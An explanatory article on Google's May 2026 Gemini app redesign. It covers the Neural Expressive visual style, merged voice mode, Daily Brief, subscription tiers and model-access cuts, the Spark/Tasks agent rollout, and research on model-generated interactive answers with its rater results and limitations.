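# The May 2026 redesign of Google's Gemini app: Neural Expressive, merged Gemini Live and Daily Brief

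## The Gemini app and what Google announced in May 2026

The Gemini app is Google's consumer AI assistant. People type or speak requests to it on the web, Android phones, iPhones and Macs. On 19 May 2026, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google released a rebuilt version. The app has a new look, which Google calls Neural Expressive, and its answers can include pictures, timelines and interactive graphics as well as text. Spoken conversation now happens inside the ordinary chat. Google also introduced Daily Brief, a digest that the app prepares each morning from the user's mail and calendar. By Google's count, more than 900 million people a month were using the app at the time.

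Google uses the name Gemini for both the app and the models that run it. The models are trained AI systems that take in requests and produce answers. The app is the product built around them, including the text box, menus, voice controls, chat history and links to Gmail and other Google services. Google also uses the same models in Search and in Antigravity, its platform for writing software with AI, and outside companies pay to use them in their own products. Google can therefore change the app or the models separately, but in May 2026 it changed both on the same day. If a user liked the answers better in June than in April, it is hard to tell whether the reason was the new layout or the new model.

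The model names combine a number for the generation with a word for the class. Within a generation, Flash-Lite is the lightest, Flash is the fast general-purpose model and Pro is the most capable. Google has switched to chemical elements (Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen) for the fourth generation, which it first showed in September 2026.

### From Bard to Gemini

Google opened its assistant to the public as Bard in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bard ran on older Google language models until December 2023, when Google began moving it to the first Gemini models. In February 2024 Google renamed the assistant Gemini, released an Android app and started charging for a better tier, Gemini Advanced. In August 2024 it added Gemini Live, which lets users talk with the assistant in real time.

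By the spring of 2025 the app had become a collection of tools, and users needed some knowledge to choose among them. The model menu that 9to5Google (2025) listed that March had five entries: a Flash model for everyday tasks, an experimental Flash model for harder reasoning, an experimental Pro model, a research tool, and an experimental option that drew on the user's Search history. Citron (2025) announced in *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost* that Google was also opening several features to free users that month, including Deep Research, which compiles long reports, and Gems, which are versions of the assistant that users set up for particular jobs. The Search-history option was a small experiment, but Google already planned to add YouTube and Photos to it, and Daily Brief continues that work.

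In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini Advanced with a plan called AI Pro and added a much more expensive plan, AI Ultra, at $250 a month.

Despite these additions, the app in early 2026 still worked much as chatbots had in 2023. Users typed, and the app replied mostly in text. To have a spoken conversation, they had to tap a Live button first, as Engadget explained in *Google's redesigned Gemini comes with a new interface and AI models*. Live then opened as a separate full-screen mode, which the redesign removed, as 9to5Google reported in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Neural Expressive’ redesign, 3.5 Flash, 24/7 Spark agent* (2026).

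### What Google announced, and who got it

Google's launch post, *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), lists six items, which Google released to quite different groups of people.

Neural Expressive, a design language, had the widest release. A design language is a shared set of rules for how a product's screens look, move and respond. Google began rolling it out worldwide on 19 May to free and paying users on the web, Android and iOS. The same release brought Gemini Live into the main chat, introduced the new form of answers, and reworked the microphone, which is supposed to wait through a speaker's pauses. Google said a choice of regional dialects for the assistant's voice would come "soon". It did not list the Mac app among the places where the new design would appear.

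Google launched Daily Brief the same day but much more narrowly, offering it only to US subscribers to any of its three paid plans who opted in.

Google also added a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to the app on launch day. It beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, agentic and multimodal benchmarks, according to figures 9to5Google reported. Paying subscribers worldwide got Gemini Omni, a model that makes and edits video from text, pictures and clips. Gemini Spark is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps and can act outside the chat. Google gave it to selected testers that week and planned to open a test version to US subscribers of AI Ultra the week after. It also planned to bring Spark and some new dictation features to the Mac app over the summer.

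Free users in Europe got the new look, the merged voice mode, the new answers and a new model, and paying users there also got video generation. Daily Brief and Spark both required a US account. Daily Brief also required a subscription, and Spark required an AI Ultra plan, which started at about $100 a month. Most of the launch publicity was about agents, as headlines like Android Authority's *Google turns Gemini into a proactive AI agent* (2026) suggest, but most of the app's users received a redesign and a faster model on launch day.

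### The plans and what they cost

Anyone with a Google account can use the app for free, within limits. Google also sells three paid plans, AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026 with three tiers* (2026) lists the US prices in May as $7.99 a month for Plus, $19.99 for Pro and $99.99 and up for Ultra. Plus came with 200 gigabytes of storage, Pro with 5 terabytes and a limited version of YouTube Premium, and Ultra with 20 terabytes and the full YouTube Premium. Because the plans bundle these other services, their prices are a poor guide to what Google charges for the assistant alone.

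Until the launch, Ultra was a single plan at $250. Google cut its price to $200 with the same capabilities and added a second Ultra plan at $100, aimed at developers and other heavy users (Google, 2026). Plus and Pro kept their prices, according to Android Authority. The two Ultra plans differ mainly in their usage limits, though a few features are only in the $200 plan, such as Project Genie, a research prototype that generates explorable worlds. Both plans included Spark, and by the time it arrived, the lowest price of an Ultra subscription had dropped by 60%.

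Google also began limiting use by computation instead of prompts per day, so a long chat, a complicated request or a video uses up more of the allowance than a short question. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user hits a weekly ceiling. A subscriber who reaches the cap on the biggest models drops to smaller ones. According to Google's help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, the new system started on 17 May for adults, two days before the conference, and on 24 July for users under 18.

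That page gives the limits only as multiples. Plus has twice the standard limit that free users get, and Pro has four times that limit. The two Ultra plans have five and twenty times the Pro limit, or twenty and eighty times the standard one. The page does not state the standard limit, so readers can compare the plans but cannot work out how many questions each one covers.

| Plan | US monthly price, May 2026 | Usage limit, free plan = 1 | Models in the chat under the October 2026 rules |
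|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | Flash-Lite |
| AI Plus | $7.99 | 2 | Flash-Lite, Flash |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro, Gemini 4 Argon |
| AI Ultra (lower) | $99.99 | 20 | As AI Pro |
| AI Ultra (upper) | $200 | 80 | As AI Pro |

### Which model answers

The limits in the last column of the table give free and Plus users fewer models than they had in the summer. In June, free users could choose between Gemini 3.5 Flash and the lighter Flash-Lite, and could use extended thinking with either, according to Android Authority. From 9 October, free accounts have only Flash-Lite, according to Google's help page. Plus subscribers keep Flash but lose Pro on a date that Google said it would email to them, while Pro and Ultra subscribers lose nothing.

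Mehta (2026) described the cut bluntly in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*. Google gave no reason for it in its help documentation, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The obvious explanation is that Google may have wanted to reduce costs, since it had started rationing by computation five months earlier, but this is a guess.

Free users now see "Auto" in the menu instead of the name Flash-Lite, and they can no longer switch models by hand, according to Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*. All users can now choose a low, medium or high effort level. A higher level gives a more thorough answer and uses more of the allowance. It is not quite clear which version of Flash-Lite free users have. Mehta gave the version as 3.1, but Android Authority had listed 3.5 Flash-Lite in the app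 in June, and Google's help page has no version number.

The redesigned app relies on the model to lay out its answers. Free accounts could use 3.5 Flash in the summer, but since October they have had a lighter model. Reviews of the free app from May or June therefore tested a better model than free users have now.

On 13 October, four days after the cut, Google opened its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to Pro and Ultra subscribers (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Google had first shown the model on 30 September, when only a small group of testers working on cybersecurity defence could use it (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). For everyday use, Google promised better reasoning and plainer writing, with less hedging and fewer clichés (Oberoi, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*, 2026). Google seems not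 to have kept an earlier promise. In May, 9to5Google reported that a Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow within a month, but in early October Mehta still counted 3.1 Pro as Google's latest advanced reasoning model.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October and again limited initial access to cyber defenders, Rijo reported. In November, Google added the third member of the family, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to the app as the model behind the agent that had started out as Spark.

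### After the launch

Google was giving free accounts its agents while taking models away from them. Daily Brief became free in the United States on 8 September (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). Spark took longer. In July Google extended it to Pro subscribers in the United States and to Ultra subscribers in most of the world, excluding the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). In October the company moved Spark from a side menu to the home screen of the mobile app, behind a button labelled "Task" (Kerns, 2026, *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*). It also renamed the feature Tasks.

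The most recent large change came on 17 November, when Google made its Tasks agent free in six countries, as Woodward announced for the company in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). Europa Press lists the countries as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India in *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026). Steele reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (2026) that the update also let the agent phone businesses and make purchases, though Europa Press lists both abilities as available only in the United States.

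Free users in those six countries therefore get a fourth-generation model when they give the app a task, but probably still get Flash-Lite when they ask an ordinary question. Europa Press mentions Hydrogen only in connection with Tasks, and Google's October rules gave free chat only Flash-Lite.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Google releases Neural Expressive, the merged Gemini Live and Gemini 3.5 Flash; Daily Brief starts for US subscribers; Ultra falls from $250 to $200, with a new $100 plan below it |
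| 24 July | Spark opens to US Pro subscribers and to Ultra subscribers in most countries |
| 8 September | Daily Brief becomes free in the United States |
| 30 September | Google shows Gemini 4 Argon, for selected testers only |
| 9 October | Free accounts lose Flash and Pro and keep Flash-Lite |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon reaches Pro and Ultra subscribers in the app |
| Mid-October | Spark moves to the home screen as "Task" |
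| 28 October | Google reports more than one billion monthly users and announces Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 17 November | Tasks, formerly Spark, becomes free in six countries |

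## What Neural Expressive changes on the screen

Neural Expressive is the part of the May release that nearly every user of the app has seen. Google calls it a design language, which includes a logo, themes and a component library, along with rules for using them, such as how large a button should be and where it belongs. Gemini's logo is a sparkle, which Google's designers drew as the gap between four touching circles. A theme changes only the colours on the screen. For example, Android Authority found one in test versions of the Google app that tints Gemini's pop-up panel to match the phone's wallpaper. A component library is a kit of ready-made buttons, menus and toolbars for developers.

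In its launch post, Google lists animation, brighter colours, new type and haptic feedback (the small vibrations a phone makes when touched) as parts of Neural Expressive. The redesign also includes the new format for answers. Josh Woodward, Google's vice president for Gemini, said at the I/O keynote that "good design is about how it works", according to Dezeen's *Google rolls out Neural Expressive redesign of Gemini AI tool*, and most criticism since then has been about how the redesign works.

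### The new home screen

The old Android app opened on a white-and-grey screen with a small greeting and a few suggestion chips, which are short buttons with suggested requests. A row of separate buttons ran along the text field. Google knew that people found the app cluttered. Gizbot's *Google Admits Gemini Needs Work* reports that users had complained on X and Reddit that ChatGPT was easier to navigate, and that Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind told one of them the company was making a "huge investment" in fixes.

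The new home screen is much emptier. A blue-and-white gradient fills the background, with the Gemini logo and a larger greeting in the middle. The text field is now a pill-shaped box detached from the keyboard. On a phone it has three buttons: a plus sign, a microphone for dictation, and one for Gemini Live.

According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Neural Expressive’ redesign* (2026), tapping the plus sign opens a panel from the bottom of the screen. The top row, for adding things to a prompt, shows Photos, Camera and the user's recent images. Files, Google Drive and notebooks are under "More uploads", which users have to scroll to reach. Below that row are tools for producing images, video, music, guided lessons and long research reports. The panel also has the switch for Personal Intelligence, which lets the model draw on the user's other Google apps.

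The side menu, or navigation drawer, now fills the whole screen. It has entries for new chats, search, the user's library, Gems and notebooks, followed by recent conversations. The text is thinner throughout. A critic at Android Authority identified the font as Roboto, Android's usual typeface, in a much lighter weight, with heavier strokes for more important words.

| Control | Old Android app | After the May 2026 redesign |
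|---|---|---|
| Attachments | Own button by the text field | Top row of the plus menu |
| Tools, such as image or video creation | Own button by the text field | Lower part of the plus menu |
| Choice of model | Button by the text field | Top left of the screen |
| Account switcher and settings | Top of the screen | Bottom of the side menu |
| Suggested prompts | Chips on the home screen | Removed |
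| Pinned Gems | Side menu | Unpinned; Gems has a single entry in the side menu |

In May 2026, Google moved the model picker back to the top of the screen. It had been there until Google moved it down into the prompt box while the app still ran on Gemini 2.5 models, as 9to5Google reported in *Gemini redesign moves model switcher into the prompt bar*.

Users did not choose when to get these changes. Google appears to have turned them on from its own servers, and some Android users had them on 18 May, the day before the conference, according to Android Authority's *Android users are finally starting to see Google's major Gemini app design* (2026).

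### What the gradients and motion are for

When someone sends a prompt in the new app, the top half of the screen glows and cycles through the colours of the Gemini icon until the answer starts. The old app showed a small spinning icon.

Google's fullest explanation of such effects is Google Design's *Illustrating the Gemini App*, published in January 2026, four months before the company announced Neural Expressive. It covers the gradients that Gemini already had and compares the designers' task to that of Susan Kare, who drew the icons for the first Macintosh. Her trash can and paintbrush used familiar objects to show new users what a computer could do. An AI assistant has no obvious object to represent it, so the Gemini team chose moving colour.

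Each gradient has a sharp, almost opaque leading edge and a fading tail, designed to draw the eye to whatever matters most on the screen. While the app transcribes speech, the colour gathers and spreads. Every animation has a definite start and end, which is supposed to show users that the app has registered their actions. Movement inside the shape represents the model's "thinking". The rounded forms and soft edges are meant to reassure people who find the system hard to approach. The post mentions haptics only in passing, as another way to make the app feel easy to use, and does not explain what any particular vibration means.

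The designers also wanted "to make the system feel alive", and they write that showing the model's activity helps to "personify" the assistant. This aim is the part of the approach most open to objection, because a shape that ripples while the model works suggests that somebody is in there thinking. The design magazine urdesignmag wrote approvingly that "Gemini now breathes" and that the interface seems to have a rhythm of its own. Critics who worry that people credit chatbots with minds could cite that comment as evidence.

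The glow may also make waits feel shorter. Google's researchers have compared progress indicators for a different design system, partly to find out which ones had this effect.

Google Design answers that the alternative would be an impenetrable machine, and that motion makes the processing "feel more transparent". That is a fair reply about delay, since an animation shows people that the app has not frozen, though the old spinning icon did that too, with less show. The reply is weaker on the question of minds, because the glow doesn't show what the model is doing or how long it will take. The model's written reasoning would be more informative, but eWeek's *Google Gemini Gets a New Look*, which covered the new interface when some iPhone users first received it, found the reasoning behind an overflow menu. Google Design cites no study of whether the gradients change what people believe about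 the assistant, so both the worry and the reassurance are untested.

### Material 3 Expressive and its 46 studies

Google has much better evidence for an earlier design language, Material 3 Expressive, which it released in 2025. It is an update to Material Design, the system of rules and ready-made parts that Google has offered app developers since 2014. According to Dezeen's *Google ushers in age of "expressive" interfaces with Material Design update*, the update added brighter colour, a larger set of shapes that morph into one another, and buttons that spring into place as if they had weight.

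Neural Expressive has much in common with Material 3 Expressive, and Design Compass' *Neural Expressive, Google's new design language* (2026) presents it alongside Google's wider push for the older system on Android. But Material 3 Expressive is for any app, from email to a music player on a watch, and designers decide in advance what goes on each screen. Google built Neural Expressive for Gemini, where much of the screen is an answer that the model lays out on the spot.

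Google's researchers spent three years on Material 3 Expressive and ran 46 studies with more than 18,000 participants, according to Google Design's *Better, Easier, Emotional UX*. They studied how designs made people feel through surveys and focus groups, which designs people preferred through experiments, and how quickly people could understand an interface through usability tests. To measure speed, they had people wear eye-tracking glasses in a lab and use ten apps. Participants used an expressive version and an older Material 3 version of each app, in random order.

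Participants spotted the main controls up to four times faster in the expressive versions. Older adults usually take longer to find a control, but in these versions people over 45 were about as quick as younger participants. Most people preferred the expressive designs, especially 18-to-24-year-olds, at up to 87%.

The fourfold figure is a maximum. Google says many of the apps came close to it but doesn't give an average or say how many people wore the glasses. In the one case it describes fully, an email app, the designers had changed several things at once. The old Send button was small and shared a toolbar at the top of the screen with other controls. The new one was larger, had its own colour and was just above the keyboard, where people were already looking. A bigger button in a better place would probably be easier to find in any style, so the result is rather weak evidence for expressive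 design itself.

Some of the expressive designs were harder to use. When the team replaced the scrolling list of songs in a playlist with scattered album covers, people called the result modern and exciting but had more trouble using it. Removing the text labels from the actions in an email app also made the app harder to use. A "strong minority" preferred calmer screens. People's unfamiliarity with the new style also affected the results.

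All of this research tested a different system. There appears to be no published test of Neural Expressive, and the speed results for Material 3 Expressive are no substitute for one. The earlier finding about labels may be the most likely to apply. The redesigned Gemini app removed its worded suggestion chips and put its tools behind an unlabeled plus sign. For the first few days, the model picker was a small arrow with no model name beside it. These changes resemble the one that hurt the email app in Google's own tests.

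### How people reacted

Reviewers mostly liked how the new app looked but disliked trying to find things in it. Android Authority's *I tried Gemini's redesigned Android app. Here's what Google got wrong* (2026) compared the old and new versions on different phones for two days. The reviewer thought the new version was easily the best the app had ever looked, but kept wanting to use the old one. The reviewer complained mainly about the plus menu and said Google had "merely moved the clutter to a new place". People associate a plus sign with attachments, so a newcomer would have little reason to look there for a video generator.

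Android Authority's *Gemini’s new app design makes me worried for the future of Android* reports that, after a month of use, its writer still had to stop each time to work out which of two icons in the panel adds a picture and which creates one. The large Photos icon adds a picture, and a smaller icon creates one. The writer also found the thin lettering a bit harder to read, but the account switcher was the biggest annoyance. In Google's other Android apps, a single swipe on the picture at the top right changes from a personal account to a work one. In Gemini this now took two gestures, and the menu closed after each switch. The writer liked the animation, the colours and the slightly better haptics.

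Jetstream Blog's *Gemini UI Major Renewal* (2026) reported that the update removed Gems that users had pinned to the side menu, and predicted that this would be unpopular. The most positive comments were about voice. In *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live*, Snyder (2026) found the new Live interface useful for everyday questions and thought less of the main chat.

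These reviews are a small sample from writers who follow the app closely. Two come from one outlet, and all date from the first month or so, when any rearranged screen is irritating. Someone who has one account and has never pinned a Gem may have lost nothing. Still, the two longer reviews agree about the plus menu, and Google has since acted on some of the complaints. It put the model's name next to the picker within days. By 6 November the account switcher was available at the top right of the home screen again, according to *Google is quietly reworking Gemini’s sidebar and testing a new overlay animation* (Rao, 2026).

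Gems became even harder to reach in October, when Google rearranged the side menu on Android, moving search to the top right and the library up to second place (Li, 2026, *Gemini for Android rolls out side panel and settings redesign*). The new menu shows five entries and hides the others behind "More". Gems came last of the eight entries on the phone shown in HelenTech's *Android 版 Gemini アプリ、サイドパネルと設定画面が刷新。設定項目が 1 ページにまとまる*. Google probably had little reason to place them higher, because it was about to retire them. It had already told users that it would start converting their Gems into "skills", a feature it introduced with Spark, on 17 November (Li, 2026, *Gemini app replacing Gems with skills in November*).

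Google may also undo a more recent change, the "Chat" and "Task" buttons on the home screen. Only a couple of weeks after they appeared, Schenck (2026) found an unreleased setting that would let users pick one of the two as a default (*Google may already be having second thoughts about this recent Gemini change*).

### From the app to the rest of the phone

Many people on Android use Gemini without opening the app. They hold down the power button, and a panel called the overlay appears on top of whatever is on the screen. The overlay kept its old look in May, so these users saw little of Neural Expressive at first.

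Google extended the style in stages. In July it reached the Mac app, where a coloured gradient briefly surrounds the prompt bar at launch and thin outline icons replace the old ones. Li (2026) noted in *Gemini for macOS gets Neural Expressive, AI Mode on Android redesigned* that the Gemini panel in the Chrome browser still had the previous design at that point. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Gemini’s new blurred UI is finally reaching Android phones* that Google began replacing the overlay's floating card on Android phones with a full-screen frosted-glass effect at the start of August.

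The animated version of the overlay came first to Google's Pixel 11 phones. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google is giving Gemini's overlay a literal sparkle on your Android phone* that Google began sending it to all Android phones at the end of October, through an update to the Google app. When the overlay opens, sparkles and tiny dots surround the "Ask Gemini" box. The box then settles with slightly shaded edges that make it look three-dimensional, though the shading is hard to see in light mode. Gangwar mentions no change in what the overlay can do.

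A week later Rao found Google testing a longer version of the animation, which starts with the same dots and ends in a glow along the bottom of the screen. Google has also been working on a Neural Expressive animation for Android Auto, its system for car displays (Gangwar (2026), in *First look*), and on a round, dotted button to replace the pill in Gemini Live (Oberoi (2026), in *Google's working on a new look for Gemini Live*). Android Authority found all three in unfinished versions of Google's apps, and Google may never release some of them.

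## Answers that the model lays out itself

Google wrote in its launch post that Gemini "now designs tailored responses in real time" in the redesigned app. An answer can include timelines, graphics and a narrated video. 9to5Google reported that even plain answers are supposed to put the most important information at the top, in bold.

According to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), the interactive formats appear only "for specific topics", which the company does not list. At launch, two of the formats, pictures that users can explore layer by layer and video overviews of 30 to 60 seconds, worked only in English and only with the Pro model. Free accounts no longer have Pro, so free users cannot get either format unless Google has dropped that requirement.

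### Formatted text, templates and generated pages

In generative UI (user interface), a model produces the layout and interactive parts of an answer as well as its content. People often confuse it with two simpler techniques.

For most chatbot answers, the model writes in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold words, lists and tables, and the app turns it into formatted text. The result is easier to read than plain text, but users can only read it.

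Other answers use a template. Programmers build a weather card or a map in advance, and the model chooses one and fills in the details. *Generative UI*, a Google Research paper (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), gives Bard's 2023 connection to Google's other apps as an example. Templates are quick and dependable, but they cover only the needs that programmers foresaw.

In the paper, "generative UI" means that the model writes the code for a whole interactive page to answer a single question. The model also selects the page's controls, such as a slider, to suit that question.

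In a middle approach, the model writes a short description of the parts to display, and a fixed program draws them. OpenAI appears to use this method for Intelligent UI, a similar feature launched in ChatGPT with GPT-6. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (Huang, 2026) infers this from the announcement, since OpenAI has not published the format.

By the 1990s, researchers were generating interfaces from abstract descriptions of tasks. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) calls the new systems a "stochastic continuation" of that work. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, so the same request can produce a different page each time.

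### How Google's research system builds a page

Leviathan and colleagues print a sample of the instructions they gave the model, about 3,000 words from an early prototype. The system adds these instructions to the user's request, along with the date and the user's location if the user has shared it.

The instructions strongly encourage interactive answers. If someone asks for the time, the model should build a clock application, and if someone types "ant colony", it should build a simulation with controls for the number of ants. The instructions forbid dummy buttons and invented data, and require a web search for any question about a particular person, place or event.

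Before writing any code, the model has to plan. It identifies what the user wants, chooses a suitable kind of application, and lists the facts and pictures it will need. It then searches for them, generates about a dozen feature ideas, and drops any that are weak or that it could not verify.

Next the model writes a single web page, using HTML for its structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for its behaviour. For each picture, the model writes a web address that makes Google's server either generate an image or search for one. The user's browser then fetches the picture directly, so the model doesn't have to handle it.

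Small programs called post-processors then correct common faults. They insert the access keys that services such as Google Maps require, repair broken CSS, and deal with icons that the model made up. One adds code that reports any errors in the user's browser. The browser then displays the page. If the user asks for a change, the model rewrites the whole page.

The long instructions help modestly. Raters preferred answers produced with them to answers produced with a minimal prompt, which told the model only how to get images and produce valid HTML. The gap between the scores works out to a win rate of about 58% for the full instructions.

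### From two experiments to the main chat

*Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* describes two generative UI experiments that Google added to the app on 18 November 2025. Visual layout produced a magazine-style answer with photos and modules, such as a three-day Rome itinerary that users could adjust. In dynamic view, the model coded a custom interface, which Android Authority described as a small app or website with tabs, images, maps and fields to fill in.

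Users had to turn on visual layout or dynamic view from the Tools menu, and Google gave some people only one of the two so that it could compare them. Its help page, *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*, says that dynamic view did not work in the mobile app and that visual layout took its pictures from approved websites instead of generating them. 9to5Google's *Gemini’s generative UIs are the future of ‘there’s an app for that’* predicted that the app would eventually create an interface automatically when a question needed one.

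In April 2026, Google added simulations to the ordinary chat. *The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026) gives the example of a user changing the moon's initial velocity or the strength of gravity to see whether the orbit stays stable. According to PPC Land's *Gemini app now builds interactive simulations from a single prompt* (2026), users had to select the Pro model, and the easiest way to get a simulation was to start the prompt with "show me" or "help me visualize". With the May release, the model began choosing the form of every answer. Android Authority reported that Google extended the simulations to Workspace accounts in August.

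It is unclear how much of the research system is in the app today. Google has confirmed the link for dynamic view. In a blog post introducing the paper, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) described dynamic view as "built upon our generative UI implementation". Google credits its Gemini models for the May answers but names no method. According to PPC Land, the model most likely writes JavaScript for the simulations, but Huang notes that Google has not documented their format.

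The research system often needs a minute or two to write a page, which would be far too slow for ordinary chat and suggests that Google does something different for most answers. The app may use ready-made parts for timelines and picture layouts and write new code only for simulations, but this is a guess. Google's published results therefore apply fairly directly to dynamic view, but much less so to the answers most people now see.

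### What the raters preferred

For their main test, Leviathan and colleagues randomly sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and removed eight that were nonsensical or sensitive. They prepared five answers to each prompt: a web page made by a human expert, a generated page, a Markdown answer, a plain text answer, and the top Google Search result. Raters saw two answers side by side and chose one or neither. Two raters judged each pair.

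The researchers also ran the test on 100 information-seeking prompts they chose themselves, such as "History of tea" and "Which phone is the best?"

| Format | Elo score, LMArena prompts | Elo score, Google's own prompts | Generative UI against this format, LMArena prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page by a human expert | 1800 | 1822 | Won 35%, lost 50% |
| Generative UI | 1736 | 1727 | |
| Markdown | 1438 | 1386 | Won 83%, lost 14% |
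| Top search result | 1352 | 1424 | Won 90%, lost 7% |
| Plain text | 1174 | 1141 | Won 97%, lost 3% |

Only the gap between two Elo scores matters. On the usual scale, if one format is *d* points ahead of another, its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Generative UI is 298.5 points ahead of Markdown, so its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 0.179), or about 85%. That is close to the actual result if neutral ratings count as half a win. The human experts' 64-point lead gives them an expected win rate of about 59%.

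The researchers generated all the pages in advance, so the raters never had to wait for one. Someone who wants a potato soup recipe, one of the prompts, may well prefer a handsome page to a list of ingredients when both are already on the screen, but might choose differently if the list took a few seconds and the page took two minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the preference holds "when ignoring generation speed".

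The test also measured only which pages raters preferred, not whether they learned more from the generated pages or whether the facts on those pages were correct. The human experts were freelancers who typically spent three to five hours on a page, earned $100 to $130 for it, and could use AI tools. A design team with more time might have won by a wider margin.

The quality of the pages depended heavily on the model. On the LMArena prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced output errors 60% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 29%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 produced none. On Google's own prompts, even the two 2.0 models had almost no errors, and the paper does not explain the difference. It does not define an output error, but the faults it discusses are in the code, so the error rates probably do not cover false statements. The paper has no results for the much newer Flash-Lite that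 free users now have.

Some outside evidence also supports generated interfaces. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with chat answers across a range of tasks. People preferred the interfaces, with a 72% improvement in the best case.

Jakob Nielsen, a well-known usability specialist, was enthusiastic about Google's results. In *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, he argues that an ordinary website makes visitors go through menus and irrelevant material, while a generated page contains only what the question needs. He cites the first version of the paper, in which human experts led 56% to 43%, but does not think this lead matters much because nobody can hire a designer for every question. He considers the realistic competitor to be the top search result, which lost 90% of the time.

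That figure probably overstates generative UI's advantage, because people write LMArena prompts for a chatbot, and often no website is designed to answer them. On Google's own prompts, which are closer to what people type into a search engine, generative UI still beat the top result easily but by a smaller margin, winning 73.5% of the time and losing 19%.

One commenter on Nielsen's article was much less impressed, writing that these systems look good in selected demos but break when a task needs real structure or reasoning, and that lab tests rarely reflect the complexity of actual products. The comment offers no evidence, and Nielsen had already limited his claims to simple pages, excluding products like Excel. He predicted that AI would overtake human designers on those simple pages by late 2026. Google has released the experts' pages so others can repeat the contest, but nobody seems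 to have published a repeat with a newer Gemini model.

### One question, two answers

One of the paper's examples is the request "History of time keeping devices". A text answer could be very short, like the next three sentences. People first told the time by shadows and the flow of water. Mechanical clocks came later, and in 1656 Christiaan Huygens made them far more accurate by adding a pendulum. Quartz and then atomic clocks replaced the pendulum with much faster and steadier vibrations.

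Google's system instead produced a dark page called "Chronos", with a timeline that moves as the user scrolls. The timeline covers six eras, from Egyptian obelisks to atomic clocks, and each entry has a generated picture and a box with a key insight.

The text is better for someone who wants to know why the pendulum mattered, because it explains how one device led to the next. It also takes seconds to read, and the reader can copy it into notes. The timeline is better for a student who is new to the subject and wants to browse, especially since a water clock is easier to recognise from a picture than from a description, provided the generated picture is accurate. But the timeline can mislead if it gives all six eras about the same space, because the thousands of years before Huygens then look no longer than the three centuries after him.

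The best format is easier to judge for other questions. The best answer to "Is 897 prime?", another of Google's prompts, is a single line saying that it isn't, because it equals 3 × 13 × 23. A question about the moon's orbit suits a simulation because the user is asking how one quantity depends on another and can try different values. Movement alone may not add much, though. Huang notes that the evidence that animation teaches people better than still pictures is "not encouraging".

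An interface may be most useful when the assistant needs information from the user. To book a flight by chat, a user may have to answer separate questions about dates, times and seats. A generated form can collect all the answers at once and show the available flights. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a paper by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft, presents a system like this. In its survey of reviewers, generated interfaces cut the average exchange from 3.4 rounds to 1.2.

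### Delay, inconsistency, accessibility and error

The most obvious objection is the delay. Users can start on a partly finished page, which Leviathan and colleagues say cuts the wait by about half, and faster models will help further. Another idea is to have the model write a short description instead of full code, but this may not save any time. Huang asked three Claude models and an open model, Qwen3-14B, to explain 20 topics both ways. The descriptions were 25% to 48% shorter than the code, yet with reasoning turned on, no model finished significantly sooner. The Claude models did extra reasoning before they started to write, which offset the time saved by writing less.

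Generated pages also have a new layout for every question, so learning where the buttons are helps less than it does in an ordinary app. Google's researchers can give all pages the same colours and fonts by changing the instructions, but this doesn't put the controls in the same place. Their sample instructions also forbid pages from storing data in the browser, so a shopping list would probably lose its ticks when reloaded.

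None of this matters much for a question that someone asks once, but it matters more for repeated work. *TaskArtisan* (2026) compared Claude Artifacts, Anthropic's tool for generating documents and small apps in a chat, with a system of reusable widgets in a study of 12 professionals. The widgets took longer to set up, but the professionals then finished repeated tasks faster with them.

Accessibility is a more serious problem, because a page that looks fine to most people may be useless to someone who is blind. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had AI coding agents build 90 websites and found that none fully met the standard accessibility guidelines. The average site had about 80 faulty elements, and all 90 had text or other parts with too little colour contrast. Yet 80 of the sites passed all the researchers' functional tests, so a developer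 who checked only that the buttons worked would have missed the accessibility faults.

The researchers then gave the agents written accessibility guidance for some of the sites. The average accessibility score rose from 88 to 92 out of 100, but no site became fully accessible. With the general guidance, the functional correctness score fell by 19 points.

None of those agents used a Gemini model, and a full website has more places for faults than a single answer. Still, apart from a requirement for a text description of every image, the sample instructions in Google's paper include very little about accessibility. If the released app uses ready-made parts, Google can test each part once and fix it for everyone, but if the model writes new code each time, every answer can introduce new faults.

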